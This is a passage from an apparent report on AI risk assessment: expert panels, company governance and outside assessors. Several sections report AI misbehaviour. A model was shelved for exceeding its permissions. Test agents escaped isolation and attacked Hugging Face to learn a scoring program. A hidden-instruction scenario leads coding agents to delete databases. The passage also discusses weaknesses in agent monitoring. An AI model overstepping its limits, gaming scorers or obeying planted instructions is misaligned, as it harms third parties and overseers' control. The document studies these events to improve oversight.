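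Murray and colleagues invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI from universities, think tanks, research laboratories and governments. Eleven accepted and seven gave full estimates, but Murray and colleagues excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding the question. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes for each task. They thought the models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

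The individual answers are more revealing. This table averages the final estimates of the five experts who have an answer for every task in the published data:

| Time the fastest human team took | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
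| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

On the hardest task, everyone in group A said 70% or 75% and both experts in group B said 38%, so the average of 58% matched no expert's estimate. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a capable model. Group B thought neat puzzles reveal little about the messy work of making real malware. Either group alone would have seemed to agree closely, but splitting the experts up showed that the agreement came partly from the conversation each group happened to have.

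The pilot also had an anchoring problem, which some participants noticed. Because the tasks got steadily harder, they felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. A facilitator could avoid this by presenting the tasks in random order.

In December, a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The team calculated the yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons, even though the team skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without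 AI.

The experts varied a lot in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently having overlooked it. The panel also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This matters for estimates of severity because damage, unlike probability, isn't capped at 100%.

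To combine the answers, a computer program picked one expert at random, drew a value for every step from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values, then repeated this many times. This kept each expert's answers together. Averaging each step across experts first gives too low a figure when the same people are pessimistic throughout. Suppose one expert puts both the chance that the coding agent holds the password and the chance that there is no usable backup at 20%, and another puts both at 5%. With 400 mistakes a year, the first expects 16 lost databases and the second expects one, for an average of 8.5. Averaging each step first would give 12.5% for both chances, and only 6.25 lost databases.

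### Simulated experts

Human panels are too slow to fill in thousands of estimates, so the December study also had an AI model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI model would add less risk than a weaker one, even though the question stated that the more capable one could do everything the weaker one could.

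Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels by having them estimate how often various AI agents succeed at three sets of hacking tasks, where the true rates were known. With the two most advanced models they used, the estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply guessing the average of the other agents. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks. The company could use such a panel to find out which of its 50 questions matter most, and save its human experts for those.

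### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger Delphi study to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

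For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments added no further protections, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With practical, cost-effective protections, both estimates fell to 12%.

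Spreading points over severity levels also works well in a company. The two defence contractors who analysed the same equipment had to give each hazard a single grade, which hides the difference between a harm that is always moderate and one that is usually trivial but occasionally fatal. For a lost database, the administrator could put 70 points on "a week's disruption", 25 on "months of work to rebuild" and 5 on "the customer goes out of business".

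MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is true of a measured 10%, but Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The wide definition of catastrophe also matters, because a $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. The 18 risks can't be combined by simple multiplication, because the same events could cause several catastrophes at once. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%.

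The survey is most useful for choosing which risks to look at first. The coding agent's makers can't learn anything about their own product from it.

### Objections to expert estimates

Panels on AI risk are often small, and the people who agree to join may not be typical. About a fifth of the experts approached took part in the ransomware study, and about a fifth of those Saeri et al. invited directly or through colleagues completed their survey. Experts worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. In a small panel, one absence can also change the estimate. Without the database administrator, the equal-weight estimate for the backup question would have been 9% instead of 16%.

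Cooke's model can correct for poor judges only if the seed questions resemble the real one. There have been no AI-assisted pandemics to ask about, and an expert who does well on questions about ordinary disease outbreaks may be no better than anyone else at judging the risk of a terrorist using a chatbot. A company can partly solve this problem by asking about experiments it already plans to run. For example, before a trial in which 20 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with an AI model's help, each expert could predict how many will succeed. The results would show which experts understand that step, but not how well they understand terrorists.

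Forecasters also have a poor record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Simulated panels can have the same weakness. On one of the three sets of tasks that Lorenz and Fritz used, the largest error came when an agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. But raising every estimate would be the wrong correction. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of prediction), so a panel could underestimate how fast AI improves and still overestimate the harm. SaferAI avoids part of the problem by asking how much harm a model could do once it can solve a given task, rather than when it will be able to solve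 it.

These are good reasons to distrust a panel's number, but they apply at least as much to a manager who calls a risk "low". The manager is also estimating a probability, but alone and in a word that nobody can check. SaferAI tested whether a cybersecurity expert would notice false estimates among twelve probabilities he was reviewing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that the team had secretly falsified three of them, along with their reasons, and that the expert objected to all three. He could hardly have done so if the document had only said "fairly likely". The test involved one expert in a field with plenty of data, so it is little evidence of how well experts could check estimates about biological weapons.

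Numerical estimates can also reveal that people are answering different questions. Lorenz and Fritz found a consistent gap between their simulated panel and human experts on ransomware and traced it to an ambiguous instruction. The gap closed when they reworded the instruction and ran the panel again.

The coding agent's makers could check their estimate within a year. Each time the safeguard rescued a live database, they could ask the customer whether its own backup would have worked. If 20 of the 40 customers said no, both 16% and 25% would clearly be too low. The company would then know that its panel had been too optimistic about backups, and could change the panel or the weights given to its members.

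### When to report a range or a scenario

The EU Code of Practice asks companies to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what these are. The assessment team has to decide how precise an answer its evidence can support. Even Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their December study for now.

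A range is often enough, such as the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use. The three estimates for the backup question run from 3% to 30%, or 1.2 to 12 lost databases a year. Even the lowest figure exceeds the tolerance of one, so the company needs the safeguard whichever expert is right, and arguing about how to weight the estimates would waste time. The range is too wide to determine how effective the safeguard must be, because the safeguard would have to prevent 17% of losses at the lowest estimate and 92% at the highest. To settle that, the team should either get better data on backups or design for the worst case.

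If the panel splits into camps, as it did over malware, the team should report each camp's estimate and reasons instead of an average. Decision-makers can then consider which view the evidence supports, or fund a test to find out, such as a trial of one realistic attack step with and without the model.

When the experts can't agree on how a harm would come about, or their estimates differ by a factor of thousands, the team should leave out the probability and describe a scenario in enough detail for the company to test its defences against it. For example, criminals might hide an instruction in a popular piece of free software on a Friday night, and by Saturday morning 1,000 customers' agents could have read it and started deleting databases. The company can rehearse its response even though nobody can say how likely the attack is. If the rehearsal shows that revoking all the agents' passwords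 takes two days, the company can work on shortening that delay.

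## Where the team sits in the company and who decides

An assessment team can find a danger and estimate it well without affecting the decision to release a model. The people who make that decision are busy, and they usually see a summary of the team's work that somebody else wrote.

### How a finding gets lost

Suppose the coding agent's team has discovered that the copying safeguard fails on the 40% of at-risk databases that are too large to copy. Without the safeguard, the expert panel expects ten lost databases a year. With it, the company should still expect four, against a tolerance of one. The team recommends delaying version 2 until engineers fix the safeguard. Its finding then changes hands five times:

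1. The head of product's staff turn the team's 40-page report into a slide that reads "Safeguard covers 60% of at-risk databases, fix under way". The slide leaves out the four lost databases and the tolerance.
2. An advisory group discusses the slide for ten minutes and recommends release, provided that the fix is ready by launch day.
3. The chief executive approves the release by email. She doesn't mention the condition, because everyone at the meeting heard it.
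4. The release manager, who wasn't at the meeting, sees an approval and sets a date. The fix is late, but nobody has told him to wait for it.
5. Three months after the release, the board hears that version 2 is out and that the company consulted its assessment team.

By then the company should expect to have lost one database, the most it will tolerate in a year, and everyone involved could say that someone else had given approval.

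If each handover has a 90% chance of keeping the finding intact, the chance that it stays intact through all five is $0.9^5$, or 59%. Adding a second route with a single handover, from the team straight to a board member, would raise the chance that the board gets an intact version to about 96%. The 96% figure assumes the two routes fail independently, which they won't if the head of product edits both reports.

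Some remedies take almost no time or money. The team can write the one-page summary itself, and the company can forbid anyone else to change it. The release software can block the installation of a version until every condition is met. An executive who rejects the team's advice can record the reason. But the head of product may dislike all of these, so somebody needs enough power to insist on them.

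### What the Columbia inquiry recommended

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers who suspected damage tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that it is safe.

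NASA was also in a hurry. It had set February 19, 2004 as the launch date for an important part of the International Space Station, and its headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date. The shuttle programme had to meet the deadline, and it also controlled the budget of its safety staff, who were supposed to question the deadline.

The Board called for an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also run the failure mode and effects analysis, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

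An AI company could copy the rule about waivers. For the coding agent, the requirement is to lose no more than one database a year, so an executive who releases version 2 at four a year is in effect granting herself a waiver. The company can prevent this without making the assessors responsible for the whole release decision. The board sets the tolerance, an independent authority determines whether a version meets it, and the executives choose among the versions that do. To release version 2, they would have to ask the board to raise the tolerance to four a year, which is much harder than approving the release themselves.

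The precedent is limited because it comes from one accident, examined in hindsight. The shuttle also had many written requirements for an authority to enforce, whereas most AI companies have capability thresholds but no numerical risk tolerance. Without a clear requirement to enforce, an authority could only add its opinion to those of other groups.

### The three lines model

Finance, aviation and many other industries divide responsibility for risk with the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and must also manage its risks. The second line gives them expert help but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, not to management.

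At an AI company, the manager of a product or the lead researcher on a project would have initial first-line responsibility, and one executive, such as the chief technology officer, would have final responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting final responsibility between executives, because each may leave a risk to the other. The second line would consist of the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, together with legal and compliance staff. The third line would be internal audit. Schuett found in 2022 that large technology companies had internal auditors who often neglected AI's risks to society, while smaller AI laboratories usually had no internal auditors.

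The coding agent's assessment team has members from more than one line, including the training engineer from the first and the facilitator from the second. This mix is useful in a hazard analysis, but the report should go up through the second line, where the head of product can't edit it. The auditor could pick ten conditions from the advisory group's minutes and check whether each was in place on launch day, without repeating the analysis. She would probably catch the missing fix.

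Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to their existing safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their job. OpenAI, by contrast, has built its main advisory body from safety leaders. OpenAI's choice seems sensible for frontier models, because few traditional risk managers could challenge a claim about what a model can do.

The model has many critics. Schuett reports four weaknesses that other researchers found in banks. Banks rewarded first-line staff for profit rather than caution, the second line was too close to those staff, it often lacked the expertise to challenge them, and the quality of internal audit depended on the auditors. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Having three layers of checking can also give people a sense of safety without anyone taking responsibility.

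In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation used the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit on its own is slightly better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had no audit, though the survey was small and measured only perceptions. The model is probably most useful for noticing when nobody has a particular job, and much less useful as evidence that people do their jobs well.

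### Who decides at four AI companies

METR found accountability measures in all twelve company policies it compared. These measures differ most in whether the people who review a risk assessment can stop a release or only advise against it.

The reviewers in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. The advisory group dates from the first draft of the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI also gave it a fast-track process for emergencies.

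A spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said that the group's leaders rotate after one-year terms, to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. But a leader who expects to return to an ordinary team within a year has a reason not to annoy the managers there.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets out the legal responsibilities and explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Drawing on the advisory group's recommendations, the company has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning out of date. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland, for compliance in the EU, where its board also oversees severe risks. The framework doesn't explain what would happen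 if the Irish board objected to a model that the American leadership had approved.

The Head of Preparedness is among the people who can propose changes to the framework. In August 2026, however, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). If the former members now report to product managers, part of the second line has moved into the first, but little may have changed if they report to a head of safety.

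Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough and what the company will do. Before they decide, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the protections against them, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. After deciding, the two share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors.

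As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if a major part of Anthropic's case for releasing a model is that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. The extra check is useful because almost any company could use that argument to justify almost any release. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose power the exception limits, also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may decide when the exception applies.

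These two people had less to decide under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The 2026 version commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing, though the company may still choose to pause in others.

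In 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. In the three lines model, chief executives and chief science officers both belong to the first line, and they can face strong financial pressure. Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November 2026, shortly before its stock market launch, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

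Anthropic has other checks on the two. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, so many people could notice if a summary were misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full report, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one director must be able to receive any such report about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

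The company also reviews its own compliance. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers would have less reason to rush. The explanation is plausible, but a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule. An auditor who reports to the board could at least ask whether the tests improved.

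Google DeepMind uses councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, a model that reached a dangerous level of ability could go on general release only after the appropriate governance body had found its safety case adequate. Its examples of such bodies were the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The company said in 2025 that co-founder Shane Legg led the first, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, a senior director, chaired the second. These councils had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, but the framework did not specify which would decide in a given case.

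Amazon relies on its ordinary management. Under its 2025 framework, a result above a critical threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The development team then applies the safeguards, and senior leaders approve them before release. Because the senior vice president who receives the result is also responsible for the team that applies the safeguards, most of the independence has to come from the chief security officer.

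| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) | Amazon (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Three councils | Senior leadership |
| Who sits on it | Safety leaders from several departments | Two people | Executives and senior staff | Executives, including the head of the development team |
| Who appoints them | Not stated in the 2026 framework | Not stated in the policy | Not stated in the framework | Not stated in the framework |
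| Advises or decides | Advises | Decides | Decides | Decides |
| Who else can step in | Leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees | Board and Trust must approve if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | Not stated in the framework | Not stated in the framework |
| What remains unclear | How often leadership rejects its advice | What happens if the two disagree | Which council decides in which case | Whether assessors can go to the board |

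An outsider can't tell from these documents which arrangement works best, because a council with a veto may never use it, and a chief executive may accept every recommendation from an advisory group. It would help if each company published how many times its assessors had recommended against a release and what happened next.

### How companies weaken their own assessors

Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters* who tested generative AI systems for harmful behaviour or did closely related work. Several described managers who wanted the tests to fail.

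On the fifth day of an exercise, one tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to save trouble later. Another tester broke into a weather prediction system and found that his team could pause its sensors. Leaders had liked an earlier attack that produced fake disaster reports, because they thought it could serve as advertising, but when the team exposed a flaw in the basic design, they were furious and told the testers to stop. Testing usually came late in development, so a flaw of this kind was expensive to fix.

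Ren, Cheon and Li call this organisational resistance. They describe two other problems that can arise without hostility. The first, inertia, occurs when testers who know the developers well start to think like them. One interviewee said that testers who knew how a model had learned tended to look for faults in that process, and so ran into the developers' defences. This is a good reason to bring in people from elsewhere, even when relations inside the company are friendly.

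The other problem, "mediocracy", means doing just enough to avoid punishment. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether a government chatbot would produce them. This check helped with compliance but couldn't reveal harms missing from the list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would settle for being the second least compliant, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

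Testers also tended to be outnumbered and junior. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and on another, the whole test team was four part-time interns. An intern who finds a serious flaw has to report it to people who have years more experience and may decide whether she gets a permanent job.

The study shows that these things happen, but not how often. The interviewees volunteered or came through other interviewees' contacts, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of such testing. Some were university researchers, who don't deal with a product manager. The study includes no managers' accounts of the same disputes, and some of the stories each come from only one person. Most of the interviewees' work concerned offensive or misleading content in consumer products,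 often under Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say. A specialist who tests a frontier model for help with biological weapons may have much more influence.

Even so, the coding agent's makers could use the study to look for warning signs. If the assessment team has no senior members, starts work a week before launch and reports to the head of product, a short list of hazards shouldn't reassure the company much.

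### The release that OpenAI shelved

Internal tests did stop the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company had planned a public launch in October 2026 but shelved it in September because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. In the terms of the Chinese interviews, the testers found a serious problem late in development and the leadership accepted the delay.

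The company's structure does not deserve all the credit, because after the break-in at Hugging Face in July and the escape from network isolation in September, releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been a large commercial risk as well as a safety risk. A better test of the Safety Advisory Group would be a profitable model with a fault that no outsider knew about, at a time when there had been no recent incidents.

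The reports also don't show whose judgment led to the delay. The group may have recommended it and the leadership agreed, or the leadership may have been more cautious than the group. The difference matters to anyone designing a similar body. Outsiders also can't calculate how often internal tests lead to a delay, because they hear only about the stopped releases that companies announce or journalists discover.

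### What the EU Code and the White House accord ask for

The EU Code of Practice comes close to writing the three lines model into policy. Companies that sign it have to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code includes examples of who could hold each one, which the coding agent's makers could apply as follows:

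| Responsibility | Example in the Code | Task at the fictional company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board | Sets the tolerance of one lost database a year |
| Ownership | Head of research or head of product | Gets the safeguard fixed |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Sends the assessment team's report up unedited and blocks the release while a condition is open |
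| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Checks that the fix was in place on launch day |

In the Code's example, the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research or product development, which would rule out a chief science officer. This is the Code's nearest equivalent to the independence that the Columbia inquiry wanted, but it is weaker. A chief risk officer may still report to a chief executive who wants to release the product, and the Code, unlike the inquiry, doesn't require funding from outside the business.

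The Code also calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its suggestions include letting staff challenge decisions, setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and surveying staff anonymously on whether they feel able to raise concerns. A survey might well have revealed the hints to let the defenders win. But culture is harder to check than an organisation chart, and a company could follow every suggestion while its managers still made clear which answer they wanted.

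President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

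Competition could weaken such a committee even if its members are independent. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company commented after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". The argument has some merit, because a company that falls far behind has less influence over how others build AI. But directors who accept it without limits will struggle to refuse any release while a rival is close.

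A safety committee's powers and timing matter more than whether the company has one. The board of the company behind the coding agent could meet a requirement to have a safety committee and still hear about version 2 three months late. To make a difference, the committee would need to receive the team's own summary before launch, meet at a few days' notice and be able to stop the release.

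## Assessors from outside the company

Even an internal auditor who reports to the board is paid by the company whose product she checks. An outside assessor depends less on the company and will probably make different mistakes from the people who built the product. For example, engineers who have worked with the coding agent's copying safeguard for a year may trust its log, while someone who has audited banks' backups would ask to see a restored database. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons for inviting outsiders, who can check the company's safety claims and protect it against blind spots.

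Outside assessors usually have too little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment but still got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power, which he said lets them almost dictate the terms.

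### The independent safety auditor

Britain's Ministry of Defence and its suppliers use independent safety auditors to assess and audit safety work. Such auditors matched the two contractors' hazard lists in the 2006 study. According to Caseley and colleagues, an auditor is normally a qualified safety professional with significant experience, and the ministry normally negotiates access to all the contractor's design documents.

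The auditor is independent of both the contractor and the ministry's project team. That team has a budget and a deadline to meet, so it may be as keen as the contractor to hear that the equipment is safe.

An auditor with the same access to the coding agent's documents could pick a few important claims and trace each one back to its evidence. To check the claim that the copying safeguard works 99.9% of the time, the auditor would go to the log, and then to the engineer who knows that the log records a success when a copy starts. The auditor could find this without repeating the whole hazard analysis.

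An AI company has less reason to agree to such an audit. The defence contractors wanted the ministry's order, so the ministry could insist on access. A customer who pays a monthly subscription for a coding agent can't, although a government buying AI for its own use could make access a condition of the contract.

Design documents also reveal less about a machine-learning system than about a vehicle. The auditor would need the training data, the logs and the model itself, which are among the things an AI company most wants to keep secret.

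### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

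*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail the terms on which OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. The outsiders were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI.

| Term | What the investigators had |
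|---|---|
| Time | Two days on site at first, six in the end |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Models | One of the two models involved, but not the main one, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Company systems | No direct access, but OpenAI supplied extra data on request |
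| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | A 91-page report, from which OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

The extra four days changed the investigation. During the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of steps in the break-in. This kind of search can miss an agent that did something nobody thought to search for. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that used the main message board.

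To check whether this larger set was complete, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An outside team can check a hazard list in the same way, because the method doesn't rely on the company's idea of what matters.

More time also helped the investigators understand what they were reading. They had thought a word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and found out only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They had AI search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but still didn't have time on that visit to read and use much of the analysis for three of them.

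The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
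- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked.

A company deciding whether to release its next model would need answers to most of these questions.

The investigators also relied on AI to read the records, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The company under scrutiny supplied the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the model was partly checking copies of itself. Its write-ups often adopted the point of view of the agent they described, and one didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

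The Indian Express also criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms and limiting the scope to a single week. The agreed period was June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI's own report came out on the same day. That report covered the incident's full two months in less depth. The outside assessors hadn't seen it before publication, and checking it wasn't within their scope.

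The published text was partly negotiated with OpenAI. The company allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and its comments led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. Their openness makes the report more credible, but any assessor who hopes to be invited back would face the same pressure.

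METR and Redwood ran a second exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, overlapping with the first. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and the two found several new weaknesses. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that couldn't show where OpenAI had removed material. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in live use, but they hadn't verified this.

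### Anthropic and Accenture

Embedded assessors come from an outside organisation and work inside an AI company to examine its safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. That access ought to include internal messages, since employees can read many of them.

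Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic says they are developing products together for heavily regulated industries. An Accenture team that found a serious problem at Anthropic could therefore hurt sales elsewhere in its own firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

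Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which didn't address the conflict, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding aren't settled. This leaves the publication rights as a weak point, because even a team with full access can't inform the public if its client decides what is published.

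Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. It says it is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and is in early discussions with several other organisations. METR doesn't sell consulting to Anthropic's customers, so it has much less to lose from a critical report than a firm that does.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House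 accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Staff it can speak to |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Approved employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | None listed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | None listed |

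Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models, during training, testing and internal use, to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data look bad, and Apollo can suggest employees to interview.

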